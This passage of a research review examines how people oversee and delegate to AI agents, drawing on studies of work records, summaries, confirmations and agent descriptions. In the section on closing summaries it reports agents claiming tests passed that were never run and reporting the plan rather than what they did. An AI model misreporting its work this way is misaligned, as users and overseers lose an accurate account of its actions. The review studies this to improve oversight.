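Longer studies have followed the same people for months. IWM Tübingen's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project that surveys people six times over a year about their trust in AI and willingness to engage with it. WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* summarises a six-survey study, possibly the same one, of more than 1,000 people in the United States. This second-hand account reports that willingness to delegate fell over ten months, especially for personal tasks, but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. Nargund and colleagues, by contrast, cite longitudinal research in which willingness rose as AI improved.

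Average willingness to delegate does not show whether individuals kept their expectations. It could fall by the same amount for everyone, with Ines still delegating more than Omar, or it could stay the same while the two of them changed places. To find out, researchers would have to compare each person's answers about the same tasks across surveys.

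## How much of the agent's work people want to see

Ines, Karl and Ruth could each ask an agent to search for the same flat and want to see very different amounts of its work. The agent can show its work in at least five ways, some of which require far more attention than others.

| Form of visibility | What the user sees | Who is likely to want it | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | Clicks and typing as they happen | Ruth, who decides by looking at flats | High, because it lasts as long as the agent works |
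| Plan beforehand | The steps the agent intends to take | Karl, who wants to know it has understood him | Low for a short plan, and it comes before he turns to other work |
| Status signal | Whether the agent is working, stuck or finished | Ines, if it stays quiet while all is well | A glance, plus the interruption |
| Summary afterwards | A short account of what the agent did | Ines and Karl | A minute or two of reading |
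| Full record | Every action, often with screenshots and reasoning | Karl, when something looks wrong | None until he opens it, then possibly more than the task itself |

None of these does much for Omar, who wants to choose the flat himself.

The 17 experienced software developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* combined several forms of oversight. They set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed it afterwards. But several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much of it or it took too long. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) finds that earlier research commonly recommends giving users an overview first and letting them open individual steps when they need to. It adds that more visibility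 can improve oversight but also takes mental effort.

### The Apple study

The study by Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, looks most closely at what people want to see of a computer use agent's work. They first reviewed nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner, by watching demonstration videos and trying the available agents for 30 minutes each. They then drafted a list of design questions and revised it after showing it to eight designers, engineers and researchers at a large technology company. The final list has 21 topics in four groups: what users ask for, how the agent explains its activity, how users control it, and what they believe about it.

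For the Wizard-of-Oz part, the researchers recruited 20 employees of their own company who had at least read about such agents or seen a demonstration. Each participant typed requests into a chat window. A researcher in another room operated a real website with mouse and keyboard while the participant watched on screen and could press a button to interrupt. Ten people used a holiday rental site and ten used an online shop, and the researchers had planted problems in most of the tasks.

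| What happened | Holiday rental | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | A trip to Springfield, when there are several Springfields | Information on "Apple TV", the name of several products |
| The agent succeeded | A home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | A yellow iPad with the smallest storage |
| The agent got stuck in a loop | A waterfront home under $500 a night | An iPad mini in the same yellow |
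| The agent finished but made a mistake | It selected the wrong dates | It selected the wrong warranty |
| The step carried a risk | Paying for the reservation | Opening a chat with customer service |

Participants thought aloud during each task and discussed it afterwards. The researchers sorted 612 of their remarks under the 21 topics without adding any topics. This is a weak test of the list because the researchers began with those topics in mind. Cheng and colleagues don't claim the list is complete.

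Only ten people saw the risk involving payment, and only ten others saw the one involving contact with a stranger. The participants were also unusually familiar with technology, and the paper doesn't include a count of how many held each view. It is a good source for the range of things people want and the reasons they give, but designers can't use it to determine what most users prefer.

### Visible but not watched

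Participants said the agent's actions should always be visible on the screen. Seeing the cursor move let them follow what the agent was doing, and one person said it gave "a perception that human still have control". Another pointed out that watching the agent would show how thorough it had been, since someone who saw it scroll through a list of rentals would know if it had looked at only six.

Yet participants generally agreed they would be unlikely to monitor an agent closely in real life, because using an agent they had to watch would save little time or energy. Some would rather do their own work. They watched in the study because the session consisted of watching the agent.

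These two wishes are compatible if people want to be able to look without having to. A customer may find a restaurant's open kitchen reassuring and still spend the evening talking to friends. They can glance over if the food takes too long.

Letting users watch an agent work doesn't make it less likely to make mistakes. One participant said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" for someone who wasn't staring at the screen. Several people realised that errors could go unnoticed and wanted the agent to alert them, though it can only report the errors it detects.

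Participants also cared about which actions they saw. One didn't care to know that the agent clicked the only button on a page, but wanted to know whenever it made a decision. Another suggested that the agent show only the main steps and let users open the rest, much as earlier research recommends.

### What made people want to see more or less

Participants were happy to let low-risk tasks run in the background, but wanted to follow a task in real time if it could have serious consequences.

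How much people wanted to see also depended on their goal. When the goal was specific, they expected the agent to carry out the whole request and come back at the end. One person who imagined planning a trip to an unfamiliar country wanted to work more collaboratively, with the agent making suggestions along the way.

People wanted more explanation and more pauses on websites they did not know. One participant, for example, would want the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card, even though little was at stake, because they had never done it themselves. But someone who is new to a task may not recognise a wrong step when they see one.

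People who had seen the agent perform well were more confident in it and felt less need to watch. Some participants always wanted to see a plan, to check that the agent had understood them, while others found plans useful only when the task was new, long or risky. One wanted a quick look at the plan before leaving the agent to a lengthy job. Participants also wanted to know if the agent later departed from the plan.

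These conditions can conflict. For example, Karl might know the rental site well and trust the agent, but be about to spend 1,200 euros. Cheng and colleagues did not vary one condition at a time, so their study cannot show which matters most.

### What the press reported

News coverage simplified these findings. According to *Apple Study*, a report on the German technology news site heise, people prefer less powerful but transparent agents to powerful "black-box systems", whose workings they can't see.

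Cheng and colleagues did not test whether people care more about an agent's ability or its transparency. All 20 participants used the same kind of simulated agent, operated by a researcher, and could see it work, so nobody had to choose between the two. The researchers also asked participants to focus on the interaction rather than on how well the underlying model performed. Their summary on Apple's research site doesn't claim that people prefer one to the other either.

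A proper test would have to make people give something up to see the agent's work. For example, participants could choose between an agent that books the right flat 95 times out of 100 but shows only the result, and one that shows every step but succeeds 85 times. Some remarks in the Apple study suggest that people's choices would vary. Someone who wants to hear nothing until a low-risk task is finished would have little reason to accept ten more failures in every 100 attempts to see steps they don't intend to watch.

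The paper supports the narrower claim that people who were asked about one visible agent valued being able to see its work, wanted more detail in some situations than in others, and wanted a say before risky steps.

### Whether seeing the steps helps people find errors

A person might want to see an agent's work to catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well seeing the work helps people do this, in three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft computer-use agent that lists its steps, summarises groups of steps and keeps screenshots of the websites it visits.

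In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read everything it had done. Even so, participants and the agent together produced wrong results in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

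The record could also mislead people. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket contained only two.

Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of condensing it: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct.

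| Condensed record | Judged properly when the answer was wrong | Judged properly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart drew the most attention to the agent's process and was the worst at helping people spot wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The mistake is understandable, because an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and compare the right columns, then copy a number from the wrong row. The flowchart would look the same if the agent had copied the correct number.

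The comparison is only suggestive because each format came with different tasks, some of which may have been harder. The checklist also took longest, and its users went back to the original record more often.

The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half with the ordinary record and half with a new interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant steps. Half of the answers in each condition were wrong.

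| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The second row follows from the paper's averages, though the paper does not state it directly. People accepted nearly half of the wrong answers with either display. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary record.

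The clearest difference was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, perhaps because it put green ticks beside the requirements the agent had assessed as met. With so few participants, this difference is only just statistically significant, and the time saved in finding errors is not significant.

None of the three studies included people who saw only the final answer, so they can't show that seeing an agent's steps is useless, and some participants did find errors by examining the process. Participants in the last study could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Still, people who had a full record and up to five minutes to examine it accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers.

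### What a summary leaves out

Most users won't spend five minutes reading a record of the agent's work. They will read its closing message, which is also the view of the work that suits Ines best. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs of what the agents had done, using a collection of 5,851 programming sessions by real developers.

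A typical session had 59 actions, and the closing message made four claims about them. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in 11. A summary has to leave things out, and Ines doesn't need to know that the agent scrolled down. But she can't tell from the message whether it also left out a change of dates.

Some messages also reported results that the log did not support. One stated that all tests had passed, though the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found such cases by hand. They do not estimate how common these cases are because their automatic check of individual claims was too lenient.

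They did find that when the agent had kept to its original plan, the message tended to follow what it had done. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead. The measure is coarse because it sorts all activity into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and it covers only programming.

If the same happens with bookings, reading both a plan and a summary could falsely reassure Karl. Suppose he approves a plan to compare the cancellation terms of five flats. The agent finds the terms for two, gives up on the rest and books one, then reports that it compared the flats and chose the best. Because the summary matches the plan, Karl would have to open the full record to learn that the agent never found the terms for the other three.

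### Why people may like seeing the work anyway

Research on customer service offers another reason people value visible work, and it has little to do with catching mistakes. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments that used simulated websites to test how customers react when a site shows the work it is doing for them.

In the first, 266 people searched for the same flight. The site gave some of them the results at once and made the others wait between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the airline sites it was searching. Everyone got the same flights and prices. People who could see the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

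Some people even preferred to wait. In the second experiment, 118 participants tried a site that answered instantly and a slower one, then chose between them.

| Share who preferred the slower site | 30-second wait | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| The site displayed its search | 62% | 63% |
| The site displayed only a progress bar | 42% | 23% |

Buell and Norton attribute this to gratitude. Customers who see a service working feel that it has made an effort for them, and they value it more in return. Information about the amount of work didn't have the same effect. In the third experiment, some people read a list of about 100 sites before waiting behind a progress bar. They thought the service had searched 53 sites on average, compared with 28 among people who watched the search, but they valued it less. In the fourth, searching 36 sites instead of three made no significant difference to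 how people rated the service.

The effect reversed when the result was plainly bad. In the last experiment, 280 people used a dating site that gave everyone a match with the same compatibility score but varied the photograph. After a 15-second wait, showing the search raised the average rating from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photograph was attractive, but lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 when the photograph was unattractive.

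Customers can tell at once whether they like a photograph, but they may not notice that a booking has the wrong dates. If people react to agents as they did to these websites, seeing how much work an agent did could make them more satisfied with the result even if it didn't help them notice a mistake.

*Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2015) reports a similar effect when people do the work. In laboratory studies, customers who could see employees working valued the service more and thought the employees put in more effort.

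The newer evidence on agents only partly fits this explanation. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people became more confident but no better at detecting errors. But both displays in the study showed all the agent's steps, so the extra confidence can't have come from seeing more effort.

People also did not always like an agent more for showing more work. Participants in the second study ranked the original record below the three condensed ones for general preference, though those who also ranked the four for checking answers put the original first. A customer can read a list of airlines in a second, but a user has to work through a long record of an agent's actions.

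In contrast to the websites, Sidekick, the monitoring software described earlier, roughly halved spreadsheet errors compared with plain chat without making people trust the agent more. The more important difference may be that Sidekick's signals drew attention to failures, whereas the flight site displayed only effort. The message "searching 36 sites" makes the service look diligent, but a user who reads "could not find the child's price, so estimated it" knows which price to check.

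No one has yet run the flight experiment with an agent that makes hidden mistakes, so the fact that users like a live view is still weak evidence that it helps them supervise the agent.

### Confirmation before irreversible steps

If people won't watch the agent work and often miss errors in the record, they might do better to focus on the few steps they can't undo. Participants in the Apple study consistently wanted the agent to ask before such steps. The Virginia Tech students would have avoided their regret over an email if their agent had asked before sending it.

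One participant wanted the agent to check with them before buying anything that couldn't be cancelled. Another wanted it to log in, add the payment method and fill in everything else, then stop before the final click. People's limits also depended on how much money was involved. One participant expected users to soon let an agent pay for a pizza but hesitate over larger purchases. Contact with other people could be as sensitive as money, and one participant found it "a bit scary" that the agent might start a voice call with customer service.

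Participants did not want to approve every step. In low-risk situations, some were happy for the agent to make decisions while they were away and report them later. When a step was risky, they wanted it to hand back control even if they were away. But waiting for the user can mean missing an opportunity. If Karl is in a meeting when the agent asks, he may return two hours later to find that someone else has taken the flat.

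Still, such requests need not be frequent. Of the 355,942 actions in the programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one action in 310, or one for every five sessions in which the agent did anything. The share would probably be higher for a shopping agent, because most purchases end in a payment. But answering one question at the end of a booking is much less work than watching the whole search.

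A confirmation point helps only if the user can tell whether to say yes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this judgement with 36 people who had at least basic programming skills. A coding agent wrote short programs, and participants could read the code, test it and question the agent before handing the program over. Each program first had to pass an automatic check, and the researchers had warned that this check covered only basic functions. Some programs passed despite containing an error.

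Participants fixed 28 of the 71 programs with such hidden errors. They handed over the other 43 unfixed, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they had done some checking beyond the compulsory test, but the checks produced evidence that could have revealed the error in only 35 cases. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would have, because the total should then have been zero.

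Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving final approval is not enough to make users meaningfully responsible. Users also need to understand the task well enough to judge what they are approving. People may do better with everyday bookings, since a wrong date is easier to spot than a hidden programming error, but they still can't learn where to look from an "Approve" button.

The aquarium task suggests that an agent's requests might be more useful if they asked about its assumptions, so that users could notice them without watching it work. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

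Participants in the same study also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, rather than only answer yes or no. For Karl, a good request would give the dates, the full price including the cleaning fee, and the last day he could cancel. The agent would also tell him it had assumed his mother could manage one flight of stairs, and let him ask for a ground-floor flat instead.

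## Whether changing people's expectations changes what they delegate

Designers can change how they describe an agent as well as how much of its work users see. A company could describe the same booking software to Omar as a worker that handles everything or as a research partner that never pays for anything. If the description changed his expectations, it might also change what he let the software do.

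Surveys and interviews show that people who expect different things of an agent also differ in what they would delegate to it. These methods can't show that the expectation causes the difference.

### Why surveys and interviews can't settle it

A third factor, such as liking technology, may produce both the expectation and the willingness to delegate. If a survey asked 100 enthusiasts and 100 sceptics whether they see an agent as an assistant or a tool, and whether they would let it book a trip, their attitude to technology could influence both answers.

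| Invented example | See it as an assistant | See it as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80 people, of whom 64 delegate | 20 people, of whom 16 delegate |
| Sceptics | 20 people, of whom 4 delegate | 80 people, of whom 16 delegate |
| Everyone | 68% delegate | 32% delegate |

In this example, 80% of enthusiasts and 20% of sceptics delegate, regardless of how they see the agent. Expectations don't affect whether anyone delegates, but the survey still shows a gap of 36 percentage points between people with different expectations.

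Delegating tasks can also change what people expect of an agent. Someone who has let an agent book several trips successfully may start to see it as an assistant. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, but people who are keen to delegate a task are also more likely to have tried using AI for it.

Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they have measured it, but there is always something they haven't measured. They can also adjust for too much. If seeing the agent as an assistant makes Karl trust it, and he delegates because he trusts it, then adjusting for trust removes the effect the researchers are looking for. Interviews add people's own explanations, but someone who already delegates can easily find a reason afterwards.

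Observing real decisions doesn't settle whether changing people's expectations would change what they delegate, either. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more decisions to the AI when they believed more strongly that it would be right, but those who trusted automation in general also delegated more.

An experiment avoids the problem by assigning the expectation at random. If a coin toss decided which of the 200 people read about an "assistant" and which read about a "tool", each group would contain roughly 50 enthusiasts and 50 sceptics. If the description had no effect, about half of each group would delegate and the gap would disappear. Any gap too large to be chance would therefore have to come from the description.

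### "Teammate", "support" and "tool"

*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence, and the results differed. Its first study surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least weekly. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to be more accepting of it.

In the other two studies, researchers assigned the label at random. Students read about a newcomer joining their team at work and then rated it. For 485 students, the newcomer was a person or an AI, and the text called it a "teammate" or a "support". The label did not change how they saw a person. They rated the AI's agency (its capacity to reason, plan and pursue goals) at 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called a "support", a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label had no significant effect on how much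 they attributed feelings to the AI.

The last study compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" among 505 students. This time, "teammate" clearly led students to attribute more agency and feeling to the AI. To test whether this explained the label's effect on acceptance, the researchers separated the part of the effect due to attributed agency from the rest.

| Effect of "teammate" instead of "tool", in scale points | Through attributed agency | Remaining effect |
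|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Perceived ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 |

Students who attributed more agency to the AI also found it more useful, so this part of the effect of the word "teammate" was positive. The rest of the effect was negative and larger, and for students' intention to interact with the AI, the two parts add up to about −0.22 of a point. Attributing a mind to the AI may therefore explain why the word could help, but overall it did not make students more willing to work with the AI.

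The positive part is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned only the AI's label and did not control whether students believed it had a mind. Students who like AI may both see more agency in it and find it more useful, which is a problem surveys have too. The negative part did not appear consistently across the studies.

The employees and students may have differed partly because the employees had come to see a system as a teammate after it worked well for them, while the students had only been given the label. People may also resent the word "teammate". In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, Harris-Watson warns that such terms could make workers "feel like the organization is devaluing them". Karl has less reason to feel this way, since he chose the booking agent himself and it doesn't threaten his job.

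Two other experiments with labels looked at related attitudes. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI as either a teammate or a tool. Those who perceived it as a teammate felt more team cohesion, but this again compares people by what they perceived rather than by the label they were given. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people either watched a video a few minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models than the machine and tool videos did.

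### Autonomy, feelings and threat

Stories about AI often portray it as both autonomous (able to act on its own) and sentient (able to feel). Janet Pauketat and colleagues separated these traits in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented office assistant that does calculations and searches for information. Depending on the group, Corion was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

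The descriptions were extreme. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on "at any time", and when a cool breeze blew in, it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

Both descriptions greatly increased how much of a mind people attributed to Corion. Autonomy increased it by 1.47 standard deviations in the first experiment, and sentience increased it by 2.14 in the second. A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers, and an effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Across all outcomes and experiments, sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70).

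Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI in general as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, but the effect was small and shrank from 0.28 to roughly 0.24 and then 0.11. The last of these was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), even with 1,451 participants. Describing Corion as sentient increased perceived harm only in the experiment that did not also vary autonomy. Describing it as autonomous never changed support for bans on advanced AI.

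These experiments don't show that companies put customers off by advertising "autonomous" agents. Corion's autonomy included choosing its own goals, which customers don't want from a booking agent. Ines wants software that works without supervision on the job she gave it, and an agent that abandoned her expense claim to pursue a goal of its own would be useless to her. The experiments also did not test whether people would give Corion a task.

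### Explaining how a system works

A company might instead try to change expectations by explaining its technology. In *From Use to Oversight*, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the rest watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced and filtered suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, and the researchers had planted a language error in two of every five suggestions.

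The longer video taught people more about the system but did not significantly change how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. In interviews, people in both groups said they took suggestions when they were stuck or when a phrase sounded like them.

People who understood the system wrote letters with more language errors, by 0.67 standard deviations, although Rismani and colleagues had expected their letters to be better. These people also rated the assistant easier to use, by 0.60 standard deviations, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several ratings. The researchers suggest that the explanation may have made the system seem more competent and encouraged too much trust.

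Changing people's expectations may change what they delegate, but the evidence is thin. Only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 in the other group. The researchers found no clear sign that this mattered, but with so few people they could easily have missed it. Their pilot study with eight people had also pointed in the opposite direction, with the better-informed group accepting errors half as often. Because they had planned the study to detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, they could have missed smaller effects on people's use of the assistant.

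The experiment is also quite different from delegation. People asked for one sentence at a time and could delete it, whereas an agent may send the application before the user has read it.

### Earlier experiments on disappointment

Before AI agents were common, researchers mostly wanted to know how to keep people from being disappointed. They often used the expectation confirmation model, in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got. If that is right, accurately warning people about a system's flaws should make them more willing to accept it.

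Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with software that highlighted requests for meetings in emails. They made it right only half the time, because people in a pretest had expected about 75%. Some participants saw a dial showing the true accuracy, some saw examples of how the software judged sentences, and some could adjust how readily it highlighted them.

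The dial lowered people's expectations. In a first study of 116 people, those who saw it expected the software's accuracy to be about 11.5 percentage points lower than the others did, though they still overestimated it. In a second study, 325 people used the software to deal with 20 emails. Overall, acceptance did not differ significantly between those who had seen one of the three aids and those who had seen none (5.40 versus 5.25 out of 7). Seeing one raised acceptance only among people using a version that gave few false alarms but missed many requests.

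The kind of error had a clearer effect. People were more accepting of another version that missed few requests but raised many false alarms (5.65, compared with 5.12), although both versions were right half the time. Ignoring a wrong highlight is probably less trouble than entering a missed meeting by hand. A single accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide for Karl too, because an unnecessary question and a wrongly booked flat would each count as one mistake.

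Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to studying role expectations. Participants planned a trip from Montreal in a text chat with what they believed was a bot. One group read that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant". Three other groups each read one of "shrewd travel executive", "inexperienced teenager" or "toddler" instead, and a fifth read no such description. Trained customer service workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing which description, if any, each participant had read. The main study analysed data from 140 people.

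| Average rating (1 to 5) | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The modest descriptions lowered expectations but raised users' intention to keep using the bot by about 0.7 standard deviations. In a second study with more descriptions, from "toddler" to "trained professional", this intention also fell as the implied competence rose.

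Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. People who expected a professional were not disappointed on average. They rated the bot 0.48 of a point higher afterwards than before, compared with a rise of 1.61 points for the others. Even an agent that lives up to a flattering description may therefore get less credit than one that exceeds a modest description.

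Assimilation theory predicts the opposite, that people see what they expect to see, and it fits a later experiment better. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told participants that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. All of them then talked to the same chatbot, which offered mental health support, according to MIT News. People who perceived caring motives also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. But this result compares people by the motive they perceived, which may differ from the one the researchers assigned, so some of it may come from people who already viewed chatbots favourably.

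Both theories could be right about different qualities. Travellers can check whether a bot found a hotel with a spa, so they notice when its competence differs from the description, but they can't check whether it cares and may rely on the description for that. Users can easily check only some of an agent's work. Karl will see at once if a flat has no lift, but if he has been told the agent is an expert, he may assume it read the cancellation terms when it didn't.

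Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) have since found something like the contrast effect for emotional support. People rated support from AI well partly because they had expected little empathy from it. The researchers caution that these expectations may change as people get used to such tools, which would weaken the effect.

### The trade-off for designers and marketers

A third study by Khadpe and colleagues suggests why companies don't describe their agents modestly, even if modest descriptions make for happier users. People who had seen only a bot's description were more interested in trying it if it sounded competent and warm. A flattering description can therefore attract new users but then make them less likely to stay.

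Which description is better for the company depends on how many people try the agent and what share of them keep using it. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement. If it describes the agent as an expert travel agent, 300 try it and 40% of them stay, which leaves 120 users. If it describes the agent as a beginner that is still learning, 150 try it and 70% stay, which leaves 105. Because the expert description attracts twice as many people, it leaves more users as long as more than 35% of them stay, which is half the beginner's rate. But 180 people also give up on the agent, compared with 45 under the beginner description.

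Those 180 people have mostly wasted some time if they were using a chatbot, but some may have lost a deposit on their first try if they were using an agent that makes bookings. The company counts them only as lost customers, so a description that is good for the company can still be bad for the people who believed it.

A modest description has drawbacks too. Everyone in the first travel experiment had to use the bot, so even people who expected it to be as competent as a toddler found out how good it was. A real customer with such low expectations could leave, or use the agent only for trivial jobs and not trust it with a bank card and 1,200 euros. Some of the newcomers Shome, Krishnan and Das watched already expected too little of agents.

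Khadpe and colleagues suggest that an agent that attracts people by seeming competent should quickly correct the impression with a more modest metaphor. This might keep more users, but it seems deceptive if the correction comes only after they have signed up and entered their card details. A company could instead be specific from the start, for example by saying that its agent compares flats reliably but often misreads cancellation terms. Karl could then delegate the search and check the terms himself. The mixed results for the accuracy dial are only modest evidence that this would also make him more satisfied.

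Real products also differ in many ways besides their descriptions. Khadpe and colleagues point to two Microsoft chatbots built on the same technology. Xiaoice, presented as an "empathetic ear", gained millions of monthly users, while Microsoft withdrew Tay, an "AI that's got no chill", after it attracted trolls. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions can't fully explain these different outcomes.

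### Attitudes, editing and actual delegation

None of these experiments measured what people would hand over to an agent that acts for them.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Information about accuracy, or control over it | Attitudes after using the software |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Metaphors such as toddler or professional | Attitudes, including intention to keep using the bot |
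| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | The chatbot's supposed motives | Attitudes, including trust |
| *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* | Machine, tool or companion | Beliefs about mental capacities |
| *From Use to Oversight* | How to use it, or also how it works | Requests, acceptance and editing of text |
| *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* | Autonomy and sentience | Attributed mind, threat and moral concern |
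| Harris-Watson and colleagues | Teammate, support or tool | Attitudes to an imagined AI |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Teammate or tool | Team cohesion and trust |

People's attitudes toward an AI agent may not reliably predict what they delegate to it. Nargund and colleagues note that stated preferences may not match the decisions people make as a situation develops. For example, a student's intention to work with an imagined "teammate" doesn't show whether the student would give it a password.

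The studies that observed people using agents did not try to change their expectations. The 20 students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues all used the same agent on tasks the researchers had chosen, and there was no group with a different expectation to compare them with. The experiment in *Delegating or Doing?* told one group to rely on the assistant, but people can follow that instruction without changing their expectations. Someone could rely on the assistant for an hour and still think that software shouldn't choose their holidays.

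The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey come closer to testing this in one respect, because seeing an algorithm perform changed a choice that affected people's pay. But people learned how well the algorithm worked, not what it should be for them, and the algorithm made forecasts rather than bookings.

There is good evidence that changing people's expectations changes their beliefs and attitudes, and weak evidence that it changes how they use a writing assistant. No one has tested whether it changes what they delegate to agents that act. Most of the experiments changed beliefs about what a system is like. No one has tried to use a description of a system to change a wish like Omar's to choose the flat himself.

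*Delegation to Conversational Agents* (Mahmud, Singh and Shuva, 2026) proposes an experiment that would address part of the gap. It would describe an AI as either a specialist or a generalist, present the outcome as a possible gain or a possible loss, and measure how willing people are to let the AI detect fraudulent emails.

A fuller test would give everyone the same agent but randomly assign each person a description of it as a background worker, an assistant or a thinking partner. People would then choose which of their own tasks to hand over and which steps to approve. The test would also need to check whether the description had changed what people wanted the agent to be. It would need many more participants than most studies with real agents have had so far. If 40% of people delegated a booking under one description and 50% under another, researchers would need about 385 people in each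 group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

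## Whether people who accept delegation rely on the agent wisely, and what experience changes

If a description of an agent raises the share of people who delegate a booking from 40% to 50%, people are better off only if the agent does the job better than they would have.

| | The agent would do it better | The agent would do it worse |
|---|---|---|
| The user delegates | The user gains | The user relies on the agent too much |
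| The user does it alone | The user relies on the agent too little | The user is right to keep the task |

"Better" has to cover everything the user cares about, including time and enjoyment. Omar is not relying too little on an agent when he chooses his own flat, even if the agent would have found a cheaper one. Someone who relies too much may gladly hand over a report for editing and get it back with new mistakes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, describe the trust behind such delegation as the expectation that the model will do the task faithfully.

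Suppose Karl has 40 travel tasks a year: 20 flight searches and 20 changes to existing bookings (all numbers are invented). The agent would get 19 searches and 12 changes right, while Karl would get 17 searches and 18 changes right.

| What Karl delegates | Share delegated | Jobs done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 35 of 40 |
| Only the searches | 50% | 37 of 40 |
| Only the changes | 50% | 29 of 40 |
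| Everything | 100% | 31 of 40 |

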